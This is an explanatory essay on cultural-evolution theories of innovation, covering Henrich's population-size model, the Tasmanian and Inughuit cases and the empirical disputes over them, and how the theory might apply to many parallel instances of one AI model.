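# Many Parallel AI Copies and the Cultural-Evolution Account of Innovation

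## What is the cultural-evolution account of innovation, and what is a population of AI copies?

Cultural evolution is the study of how knowledge, skills and customs change as people learn them from one another. Researchers in the field borrow from evolutionary biology, asking which practices people copy, what errors they make and which versions last. On this account, a society's rate of innovation depends mainly on how many people learn from one another, how faithfully they copy, how much they vary and who is in contact with whom, and much less on individual brilliance.

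Anthropologists and psychologists developed the cultural-evolution account to explain human innovation, using evidence from foragers, island societies and laboratory volunteers. It may also apply to AI. A developer can run thousands or millions of instances (running sessions) of one AI model at the same time, and these instances can pass results to each other. If population size and contact between members drive discovery, such a population ought to be very good at it. Whether it would be depends on what the human theory assumes and on what a copy is.

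### The kayaks of north-west Greenland

In the 1850s and early 1860s, visiting explorers counted between 100 and 140 Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, on the coast of north-west Greenland. They had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char in the local streams. Their ancestors had brought kayaks to the region centuries before. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), the Inughuit remembered that such tools existed but did not know how to make them. In the 1860s, about sixteen migrants arrived from Baffin Island. One of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that "we taught them to build kayaks", as well as bows, fish spears and snow houses with long entrance tunnels (quoted in *Introducing the North Water*, Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018). The Inughuit adopted the tools at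 once, and their population, which had been falling, grew.

It is less clear why the knowledge vanished. Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, knowledgeable members of the group, whose possessions were buried with them. But Hastrup and colleagues write that the kayaks, bows and leisters were already missing when Europeans first met the Inughuit in the 1810s, after an isolation that began in the seventeenth century. A related article, *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, puts the end of kayak building "well before the 19th century". It also groups kayaks with other things that require wood, so a shortage of material may have played a part. The epidemic therefore seems unlikely to be the cause. The earlier date makes the case more striking, because it means people went without a tool they badly needed for well over sixty years, not the forty that Boyd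 and colleagues estimate, and no one reinvented it.

Researchers call a body of technique like this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge built up over generations until no individual could reinvent it alone. According to *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Boyd and Richerson and the psychologist Michael Tomasello brought the idea to prominence in the 1990s to distinguish human culture from the traditions of other animals. That distinction is now less sharp, as the later experiment in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* shows. The account of innovation does not depend on cumulative culture being unique to humans.

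### Learning from others, and choosing whom to copy

Social learning means getting a skill or belief from other people, by imitation or teaching, instead of working it out for yourself. Two Arctic expeditions show why it matters. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, got stuck in the ice at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Every member eventually died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his whole crew. Boyd and colleagues describe both expeditions and conclude that intelligence alone was not enough to survive there.

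Boyd and colleagues explain why more copying need not make a population better informed. Suppose that copying something takes less effort than working it out. While copiers are few, they do better than the people who work things out, so copying spreads. Copiers use what others have learned without adding new knowledge. As they multiply, more of them copy from other copiers, and the chain back to somebody who observed the world directly grows longer. If the environment varies over time or from place to place, information at the end of a long chain is more often out of date. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. At that point the population does no better, on average, than one in which nobody copies.

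People can get around this by relying on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copying others only when it isn't. They can also keep small improvements and pass them on, so that each generation starts from a better bow than the last. Tinkering works better than designing from scratch because a small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, while a large one rarely does. Learners can also compare several people and copy the most successful one.

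Selective copying of this kind requires little understanding. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, an archer notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and he attaches the sinew with a different plait. The archer copies all three features and gets a better bow, although only the plait makes the difference. If he copies the shape from one successful bowyer and the plait from another, he may end up with a bow better than any in the previous generation without anyone having invented anything. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes laboratory experiments in which volunteers improved a design over successive "generations" without an accurate idea of why it worked. However, people who copy everything a successful person does also copy that person's mistakes.

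### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) built a theory of invention on these ideas in *Innovation in the collective brain*. They describe a society as a collective brain, a network of people who learn from one another and so innovate together. In their view, an innovation does not depend on any particular genius, just as a thought does not depend on any particular neuron. They argue that new ideas come from serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement.

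Serendipity covers lucky accidents, including copying errors that turn out well. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber, the hard kind in tyres, when he accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove. He could use the accident because he already knew about the industry's troubles from the Roxbury India Rubber Company; someone else might have seen only a spoiled sample. Recombination joins separate elements, as when a society that has both hammers and blades arrives at an axe with a handle. Incremental improvement makes small changes to what already exists. Edison and Swan usually get the credit for the incandescent bulb, but at least 22 people had made one before them.

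All of these contributed to the kayak keel of West Greenland, whose history Boyd and colleagues describe. Hunters there could not fire guns from a kayak because it veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and out of embarrassment they hid their crude plates below the waterline, where the plates turned out to work. Fifty years of small changes then produced the modern form. The borrowed rudder was a recombination and the hidden plate an accident, and nobody designed the keel that resulted.

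Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that how fast a collective brain innovates depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and variance. Sociality is the size of the population and the amount of contact within it. A learner with access to more people has a better chance of finding an exceptionally skilled person to copy, which Henrich modeled mathematically in 2004. Transmission fidelity is how closely learners reproduce what they copy. Teaching, a longer childhood and the invention of writing all raise it, and a technique can also become simpler over time and so easier to pass on.

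Variance is how much learners differ in what they produce from the same source. Most departures from the source are mistakes, since there are more ways to break something than to make it work. But when learners choose well whom to copy, the population drops the failures and keeps the occasional success. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which countries with more varied values and beliefs were more innovative, though this correlation can have many causes.

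They argue that higher fidelity alone would bring only incremental improvement, and that higher variance alone would bring more ideas, most of them bad. The only condition they call necessary is exposure to other people's ideas. The factors also interfere with one another. Very dense contact can reduce variance because everyone copies the same few successes, so the best degree of connection is below the maximum. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, a later restatement, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) list population size and interconnection separately and replace variance with cognitive diversity. By this they mean differences in expertise and in ways of thinking and perceiving, which they trace to language, culture, experience, training and genes.

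### Darwin, Wallace and the lone genius

The best-known argument for the theory starts from cases in which people made the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* and travelling widely among islands. Other examples are Newton and Leibniz with calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier with oxygen. Muthukrishna and Henrich take these cases as a sign of recombination, in which people who have absorbed the same elements put them together in the same way, so the discovery does not depend on any one person. They add that two of the experiments testing their own theory appeared online on the same day.

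Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on case studies, which show that independent discovery happens but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research that measures its frequency across whole fields. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein models in a shared databank before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar figure of about 2.5 per cent per project. US patent disputes between 1998 and 2014 suggest a far lower rate, around 0.02 per cent of applications. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, an idea that its discoverer drops is more likely than not to stay unpublished for twenty years.

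Famous inventions have rivals much more often. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) checked about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rivals. In 105 cases more than one person or team had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 there were several successes or near-successes. Potter concedes that it is often hard to tell whether rivals were truly independent, but that can't explain so wide a gap between the two sets of figures. The likelier reason is that important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over the next five years, against 17 for the others. He also calculates that if the yearly chance for an important idea were 10 per cent, the odds of a twenty-year wait would drop to about one in eight.

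So the argument from simultaneous discovery holds up for big problems that many people can see, but rather poorly for the many ordinary findings. It also doesn't show that ability is irrelevant. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves remark that, in a population of millions, only Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus.

The Darwin and Wallace story can also be read as an example of redundancy. Once two people have the same elements, the second discovery adds little beyond insurance. Separation reduces this redundancy. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike for as long as the disruption lasted.

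### One model, many instances

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and a program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, first using a vast quantity of text and then practice tasks, until the responses are more or less what the developers want. After that, the weights ordinarily stay the same. To run the model, the program takes in some text and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next word fragment is. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

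That text is the instance's context, which consists of its instructions, any documents it was given, incoming messages, and everything it has produced so far. An agent is an instance that can act as well as answer. It can also run programs or search files, and the results are added to its context as more text. The context has a maximum length, so on long jobs the software around the model has to drop or summarise the older parts.

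A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has the file can start another instance by loading it on another machine. One machine can also run many sessions at once. A new instance needs computing power, but it doesn't need years of learning as a person does. Because all instances of a model share the same weights, they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Each differs from the others only through its context and the random sampling used to generate its text.

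A company might start a thousand instances on the design of a better battery, giving each one different papers or a different part of the problem. Their contexts diverge from there. If one instance runs a few hundred simulations and finds that a promising additive breaks down in heat, that finding is only in its own context. The other 999 may keep trying the additive until they receive the finding as text, such as a message, a note in a shared file, or a post on a forum they check. Reading it uses some of their limited context.

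When the session closes, the context is lost, and the finding about the additive is lost with it unless it has been saved. The instance may have written a note for later instances, or the company may have saved the record of the session and used it to train the weights further. A note helps only the instances that read it, and contains only what its writer put in. Further training is slower and more expensive, and the developer decides whether to do it, but if it works, every instance started from the new weights has the lesson without reading a note. Humans have no counterpart to this, as Inughuit children were not born with their ancestors' skill with kayaks.

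AI copies differ from the people in Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory in how much they vary and how accurately they copy. People differ in upbringing, language and genes, while instances of one model share all their weights. People also reproduce skills imperfectly, whereas a computer duplicates a note or a file of weights exactly, although an instance may still misread the note. In the human theory, copying errors supply some of the new material, and the loss of skill in copying is one reason a difficult skill needs many learners to survive. A population of AI copies might avoid these losses and still benefit from its size, but its members might also all have the same ideas because they share the same background. The question is whether the theory still applies to such a population.

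## Why would a larger population become more skilled?

Muthukrishna and Henrich's claim that larger societies innovate faster rests partly on a mathematical model from Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Henrich developed the model to explain how a society could lose useful skills without becoming less intelligent. Its formula also shows under what conditions skills improve and how much difference extra learners make.

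### One generation in Henrich's model

Suppose N people make fishing nets, and z measures how good each person's nets are. In the next generation, N learners all find the best net-maker and try to copy her. Copying is hard, so a typical learner falls short of her by α (alpha). Learners also differ, because some misremember a step and a few discover an improvement, and β (beta) measures how widely their results vary. The generation after that copies the best of these new net-makers.

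In the model, each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. Its peak lies α below the skill of the person copied, and its spread is β. Both depend on what is being learned and who is learning it. If something is hard to imitate, α is large. β is then small if everyone makes the same mistakes and large if people's mistakes vary widely.

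If α = 7 and β = 1, any one learner has a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of surpassing the best net-maker. A group of 100 learners produces somebody who does so in about 9 per cent of generations, and a group of 1,000 in about 60 per cent. Members of the larger group are no cleverer, but together they make more attempts, and the next generation copies only the best one.

To get a rate of change from this, Henrich used the Price equation, a general piece of bookkeeping that applies to any evolving population:

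Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

Here z̄ is the average skill, Δz̄ is its change over one generation, and f is the relative attention each person gets from learners. The first term is large when the most skilled people get most of the attention, so it measures the gain from choosing skilled people to copy. The second term is the average change in skill from the person copied to the learner. It is usually negative, because most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy.

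When everybody copies the best person, the first term is just the gap between the best and the average. In a Gumbel-distributed population that gap is β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. As for the second term, the average of a Gumbel distribution lies slightly above its peak, by β times a constant ε of about 0.577, so the average copier falls short of the best by α − βε. Adding the two gives Henrich's result:

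Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

With 1,000 learners, α = 7 and β = 1, the best person is 6.9 above the average, and the average copier ends up 6.4 below the best, so average skill rises by about 0.5 per generation. With 100 learners, the best person is only 4.6 above the average, which is less than the 6.4 lost in copying, so average skill falls.

| Learners (N) | Lead of the best over the average | Change per generation if α = 7 | Change per generation if α = 9 |
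|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | 8.3 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

Setting the change to zero gives the critical population size, below which a skill decays instead of improving:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

With β = 1, the threshold is about 616 learners for α = 7 and about 4,550 for α = 9, so a modest increase in difficulty multiplies the number of people needed by more than seven. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates the process learner by learner, finds thresholds of about 639 and 4,806, close enough to confirm the algebra.

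### What extra learners add

The rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β. That amount makes a large difference near the threshold. Doubling from 616 learners to 1,232 raises the gain per generation from zero to 0.7, while doubling from one million to two million raises it from 7.4 to 8.1. A thousandfold increase from 1,000 learners to a million makes progress fifteen times as fast, but only because 1,000 is so close to the threshold. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, slightly less than doubles the rate.

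Greater variance helps much more than a larger population. With 1,000 learners and α still at 7, doubling β raises the gain per generation from 0.5 to 8.0, more than the population would get by growing to a million. The threshold falls from 616 learners to about 19. This result depends on learners being able to recognise the best performer.

Perfect replication, with α and β both zero, is the other extreme. The formula then gives no change, whatever N is. If a million people copy the best net-maker exactly, they all become equally good, and their successors have nobody better to copy.

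The formula allows skill to rise or fall indefinitely. In his tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi calls this unrealistic and suggests a fix from his 2011 paper, *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, in which complex skills are harder to acquire. If α, the loss in copying, grows as the population becomes more skilled, improvement slows and stops when α equals β(ε + ln N). A larger population therefore reaches a higher level of skill before it stops improving. If α rises in proportion to skill, the final level for a million learners is a little under twice that for 1,000.

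### Tasmania

Henrich built the model for Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that now lies under the Bass Strait. The rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and multi-pronged fishing spears. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. The bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

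Henrich argues that isolation shrank the effective population size, the number of learners who could learn from one another. He started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, left out the children, and assumed that men and women practised different skills. That leaves about 1,000 learners for any one skill, or 800 without the older people who would be unlikely to take up something new. A fall from 5,000 learners to 1,000 would leave the easier skill in the table still improving but push the harder one into decline. (Henrich's own illustration starts the fall at 4,000, where by his formula the harder skill is already declining slightly.) This fits the finding that Tasmanian stone tools became finer in the same millennia in which bone tools vanished. Cultural drift, the accidental loss of practices in a small group, would not remove difficult practices more often than easy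 ones.

The model may also explain why nobody brought the lost skills back. A gifted person may well reinvent one, but if there are too few learners, the skill decays again within a few generations and leaves no trace for archaeologists. The Inughuit were a much smaller group than the Tasmanians. By Henrich's method of counting, they had perhaps 35 learners for a skill such as kayak building, enough to sustain only skills with α/β below about 4.1. No one knows α/β for kayak building, and the Inughuit may have lacked wood anyway.

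Researchers disagree about how much Tasmania proves, and they have often argued about fish. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and gone from the whole island by 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Henrich considered fishing the most striking loss. Allen, an archaeologist, had argued in 1979 that giving up fish was sensible for people who had seals and mutton birds to eat. Bassett suggested in 2002 that the Tasmanians may never have fished, and that the bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue to appear after the fish bones stop. He also pointed to the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate, hunted seals too, and fished with lines, nets and barbed spears. He added that his argument did not depend on fishing,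 because if Bassett was right, fishing would merely move from the "lost" skills to those that "never evolved". That is a fair defence of the model, but moving fishing to the second group would leave less evidence of actual loss.

A more damaging objection is that Tasmanians may have lost a simple skill and kept complex ones, the reverse of what Henrich's model predicts. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) write that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and piercing shells for necklaces, all of which look harder.

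The two sides disagree even about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, which they left for a separate paper. That seems right, but it means Tasmania works better as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

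### Keeping skills and inventing them

Henrich's model follows one skill at a time, and new ideas arise only as lucky errors in copying old ones. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a whole repertoire instead. Each group starts with two of the ten basic traits that can be invented from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another basic trait, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these events and measured how many traits the group ended up with and how complex and useful they were. The simulation has no individual learners, so they used the rate of loss to represent transmission fidelity, reasoning that more faithful copying makes traits last longer.

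On its own, the rate of loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30 per cent for the rate of combination and about 10 per cent for the rate of modification. Invention from nothing had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses were at most half of all events, and it increased sharply when their share fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

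Some of this follows from how they set up the simulation. Nearly every event either adds or removes a trait, so a repertoire must shrink once more than half the events are losses, which means the 0.5 figure doesn't measure how faithfully anybody needs to copy. When Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently, loss still mattered most, although modification then mattered more than combination. They also point out that their model rules out a "heroic inventor", because nobody in it can create a complex, highly useful trait in one step, so the finding that invention matters little is partly an assumption. The finding about loss is more robust, and it has some support from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a quite different simulation in which brain size and social learning evolve together. Heavy reliance on social learning evolved there across a wide range of conditions only when fidelity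 was above 0.85, and the threshold was close to 1 if the population began with individuals who mostly learned alone.

Faithful copying is very useful as long as something other than copying errors supplies new variants. In Henrich's model, variation comes only from imperfect copying, so perfect replication brings no progress. Lewis and Laland treat losing a trait and changing it as separate events, so a group can keep everything it has and still modify and combine its traits. But when groups in their simulation modified traits often and lost few, they accumulated many variants of low usefulness and did not settle on a best one.

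### Can learners find the best person to copy?

Henrich assumed that every learner can identify the most skilled person and learn from her. He knew this was unrealistic but chose it as a cautious assumption, because if skills decay even when everybody learns from the best, they will decay faster when people choose badly. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, points out that the assumption is cautious only for explaining how skills are lost. For explaining why a growing population improves, it is the most generous assumption possible.

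Vaesen tested this on a model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), who had adapted Henrich's to explain the increase in art and complex tools in the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. In their model, children first learn from a parent and may then learn from a better adult, preferring the most skilled. When Vaesen let them pick that adult at random, population size made almost no difference except in very small groups, and it made none when they favoured whatever was most common. Even with the original preference for skill, 1,000 people could sustain skills only slightly more difficult than 250 could. So even the logarithmic gains in Henrich's formula may be too large, since they require every learner to find the most skilled person in a large population.

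Vaesen and colleagues reject Henrich's assumption that learners copy the most skilled person, partly because people in small societies often learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for this by letting learners copy the best person only a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. His formula multiplies the whole rate of change by p, which slows change but leaves the threshold population size, N*, the same. That is correct only if children lose no skill on average when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as they would copying the best person, only the fraction p who copied the best can raise the top level of skill, and the threshold rises to roughly N*/p. With half the learners copying the best, that is about 1,230 instead of 616. Population size still has an effect unless p is very small.

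Henrich and colleagues answer that p is not small. They report that foragers and fisher-farmers learn first from their parents and later from people who do better, especially in skills where people differ a lot. Aka foragers, for instance, learn from great hunters. In laboratory tasks with clear differences in payoff, volunteers mostly copy successful people rather than the majority. Vaesen had found much the same kind of evidence inconclusive, particularly for people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. Both sides accept, however, that larger numbers help if learners can tell good work from bad, and otherwise help little or not at all.

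### The shape of the curve

Vaesen also replaced the Gumbel distribution with a Normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve with a thinner upper tail. Henrich's results largely held, though population size had a somewhat smaller effect. Henrich and colleagues consider the difference unimportant and argue that repeatedly selecting the best tends to produce Gumbel distributions anyway. They also cite Kobayashi and Aoki (2012), who reworked the model to track the best skill instead of the average and to let generations overlap, and found that population size had an even larger effect in large populations.

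The choice of curve hardly matters for a few thousand foragers, but it matters a good deal for very large populations. If both curves have the same variance, the best of 1,000 people is 6.9 above the average under the Gumbel curve used above and about 4.2 above it under the Normal curve. Going up to a million people adds another 6.9 under the Gumbel curve but only about 2.1 under the Normal curve. Vaesen calls the true shape an open empirical question. Any calculation for millions of learners therefore depends heavily on how often extraordinarily good results occur, which small samples show least well.

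### What makes a skill difficult?

In applying his model to tools, Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought of complexity in terms of how the parts of a thing depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) built that idea into a simulation in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*. The simulation represents a skill as a string of components, such as the steps in striking a flake from a stone, and each component can take one of two forms. How much a component contributes depends on its own form and on the forms of some of the others, so changing one step may improve that step but make several others worse. Learners copy the string with a small chance of error in each component.

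Querbes and colleagues compared groups of 10 and 500 learners over 100 generations, on 6,000 randomly generated versions of the problem. When learners merely favoured the more successful people, the larger group did better at simple skills but lost its consistent advantage as a skill's parts became more interdependent. For some skills with 50 components, even 10,000 learners did no better than 10.

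They give two reasons. Good performers stand out less, so learners often copy someone mediocre. Improvements also don't last, because copying introduces errors. With 50 components and a 1 per cent chance of error in each, about 40 per cent of copies contain at least one mistake, and if every part depends on every other, a single mistake changes the value of the whole unpredictably. When learners could always find and copy the single best person, most of the advantage of a larger population returned, except where copying errors were very frequent.

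Henrich and colleagues read this last result as confirming the original model. They add that some error rates were so high that learners ended up with more or less random skills, so no group of any size could accumulate anything. This objection applies to the extreme settings, but not to the failures at a 1 per cent error rate. The simulation still shows that a tightly interlocking skill needs very faithful copying before a larger population can help.

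Vaesen and colleagues also object that a formula about skill does not directly predict what people will do when they get worse at something. Suppose disease kills part of a fishing community, and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100. They may switch to hand lines, as Henrich's account of Tasmania implies. Or they may keep their nets because there are fewer mouths to feed, trade more, or practise longer, since skill depends on practice as well as on the person copied. This is a reason not to infer the history of a toolkit directly from population size, but it does not affect the calculation of how good the best of N attempts will be.

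That arithmetic is the most robust part of the theory. The best attempt tends to be better when there are more learners, and a population that can recognise and faithfully keep such attempts will sustain harder skills. Henrich and colleagues list a range of later models that start from other assumptions and reach a similar result "at least under some conditions". One of them, by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman (2011), doesn't require learners to choose well, because small groups lose separate traits by chance more often than large ones do.

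The exact thresholds of 616 and 4,550 are unreliable because they depend on values of α and β that nobody has measured for a real skill. The models also give different results for groups that are already large. In Henrich's formula, each further doubling of the population brings the same gain in skill. In Mesoudi's version, each doubling raises a ceiling on skill, and in Vaesen's simulations, skill gains little beyond about 250 people.

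## Do larger human populations in fact innovate more?

Henrich's model and most of its successors predict that larger populations will have more and better tools. Researchers have tested this prediction using the toolkits of island, farming and hunter-gatherer societies, patents in cities, and laboratory groups of different sizes. Larger populations did better in most of these comparisons but not among hunter-gatherers, and researchers have long disputed whether the hunter-gatherer studies count the right people.

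### Islands and farms

Islands suit a test like this because the sea limits contact, so an island's population is a reasonable guide to how many people could learn from one another. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfishing gear of ten Pacific groups at about the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool each group had and the average number of parts per tool. In a newspaper column on the study, the science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a one-part stick for prying clams off a reef and a sixteen-part bamboo crab trap with a baited lever.

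Among the ten groups Kline and Boyd studied, larger populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. The smallest, Malekula, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and the largest, Hawaii, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. A population 250 times as large had between five and six times as many kinds of tool, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. The relationship held when Kline and Boyd allowed for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each group and for the risk of running short of food. But ten groups is a small sample, and Hawaii, with some fifteen times the population of the next largest group, strongly influences the result. Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) reached the opposite conclusion using data from Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic.

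Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) also found an effect in a larger and more varied sample. Their paper, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covers 40 farming and herding peoples who made their own tools and produced food mainly for themselves, among them the Hopi, the Tuareg and the Sinhalese. They counted the tools each group used to get, grow, process or store food, and the distinct parts of those tools, and compared both totals with population size on logarithmic scales. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and temperature, which they used as measures of the risk that food would run out, raised these figures only to 30 and 41 per cent, and population remained the only significant factor.

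Vaesen and colleagues object that larger societies also have more specialists. A blacksmith can spend years on a few difficult techniques while other people grow the food, so toolkits could grow with population even if Henrich's mechanism played no part. Neither the Oceanic study nor the farming study accounted for specialisation. Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation is partly a result of accumulated know-how, because people divide up skills when there are too many for anyone to learn, and that a specialist skill also needs enough practitioners to survive. In the Levant, in the fifth and third millennia BC, a few potters made wheel-coiled pots for an elite. When upheavals ruined their patrons, the technique died out, although it was more efficient than shaping pots by hand. It lasted only much later, when enough potters practised it. This example illustrates how skills can be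 lost, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation across 40 societies comes from specialists.

### Hunter-gatherers

Most of the negative evidence comes from hunter-gatherers. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) reviews six studies in which population size explained nothing once the researchers considered other causes. Mark Collard led several of these studies and also the farming study, so he probably wasn't just finding what he expected.

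One study compared the food-getting tools of 20 recent hunter-gatherer groups from around the world and found that the risk of running out of food predicted how elaborate the tools were, but population size did not. The usual explanation is that people who may go hungry if they miss a catch make more specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. Dwight Read reanalysed the same data with additional measures and also found no effect of population. A study of 49 groups found a worldwide correlation with population on some measures, but it disappeared when the researchers allowed for risk and mobility, and there was no correlation within North America or the Pacific Northwest. Another study counted the material items and techniques of 85 groups in western North America and found no effect of population. In Texas, the number of types of stone point in use between 13,000 and 400 years ago followed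 global temperature, not population.

In the sixth study, Codding and Jones examined why people on the central coast of California gave up net fishing for hook and line between about 950 and 700 years ago. They concluded that net fishing, which takes a team, had stopped being worth the effort. Nets bring in more calories per hour and population density was falling at the time, so people may instead have lost the skill, as Henrich's account would predict. But Codding and Jones noted that the change was quick and the hooks were new, whereas a fading skill should give way slowly to something people already know how to do.

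Collard, Ruttle and colleagues suggest that foragers may differ because they depend more on the environment, because small bands may share information more freely, or because population size may have little effect below about 12,000 people, the size of the largest forager group in the earlier sample. They do not choose between these explanations.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues also checked Henrich's contrast between the Tasmanian toolkit and the "hundreds" of extra tools on the mainland. They traced the mainland figure to the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian toolkit with a rough combined total for several tribes in south-eastern Australia. Systematic counts of food-getting tools exist for five Aboriginal populations, and the gap between them is much smaller.

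| Population | Home | Food-getting tools | Parts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | Island | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | Island | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | Island | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | Mainland | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | Mainland | 16 | 42 |

The Tasmanian toolkit was at the low end, though not exceptionally small, which further weakens Tasmania as evidence of a great loss. But the three island populations have the three smallest toolkits, as Henrich's account would predict. With only five cases, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

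### Who belongs to the population?

Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, with two in favour of population size and six against. Henrich and colleagues reply that the six should not all be counted separately, because several use the same or very similar data. They also say that Codding and Jones's study of Californian fishing contains no test. That is harsh, because the study did compare the predictions of two explanations with what happened.

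Their main objection is that the theory concerns effective population size, but the forager studies use a census figure, often the number of people in whatever group an ethnographer happened to describe. Hunter-gatherers in western North America were in constant contact with their neighbours. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money, which came mostly from British Columbia, and baskets, obsidian and bows spread across the region. Yet the study of 85 groups treats nine groups of Shoshone and four of Paiute as thirteen separate populations. If bands of different sizes all draw on the same regional pool of knowledge, there is no reason to expect their toolkits to vary with the bands' head counts.

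The census figures are also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues took 15 Californian groups and compared the numbers in the forager studies with those in an older survey that included only groups with real counts. The two sources agreed on only one group. The North Foothills Yokuts had 360 people in one source and 3,900 in the other, and the Mono Lake Paiute had 170 and 7,032. Errors like these make a real relationship harder to detect, though how much harder depends largely on those two groups. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of figures is only about 0.3. Without the Yokuts and the Paiute it is about 0.8, and errors of that size would make a strong relationship look weaker but would not hide it.

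Collard, Vaesen and colleagues respond that the farming studies counted people in much the same way and did find an effect, so the method can't be biased against finding one. But many of the 40 farming peoples had their own language and territory and married among themselves, and several lived on islands, so a census of them came closer to the number of people who shared knowledge than a census of foragers did. The farming groups also varied far more in size, from a few thousand people to tens of millions, while the forager groups ran from 92 people to a few thousand. If toolkits grow with the logarithm of population, population size would produce much smaller differences among the forager groups, and these would be harder to detect.

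The critics' better argument is that foragers make elaborate tools in unproductive environments, where populations are generally thinner. Accurate population figures would support the hypothesis only if they showed that effective populations are larger where food is scarcer. This could be true if people in harsh environments kept in touch over much wider areas, but neither side measured that. The argument makes it unlikely that population size is the main reason foragers' toolkits differ. It doesn't rule out a smaller influence alongside climate, and Henrich and colleagues say they expect both to matter.

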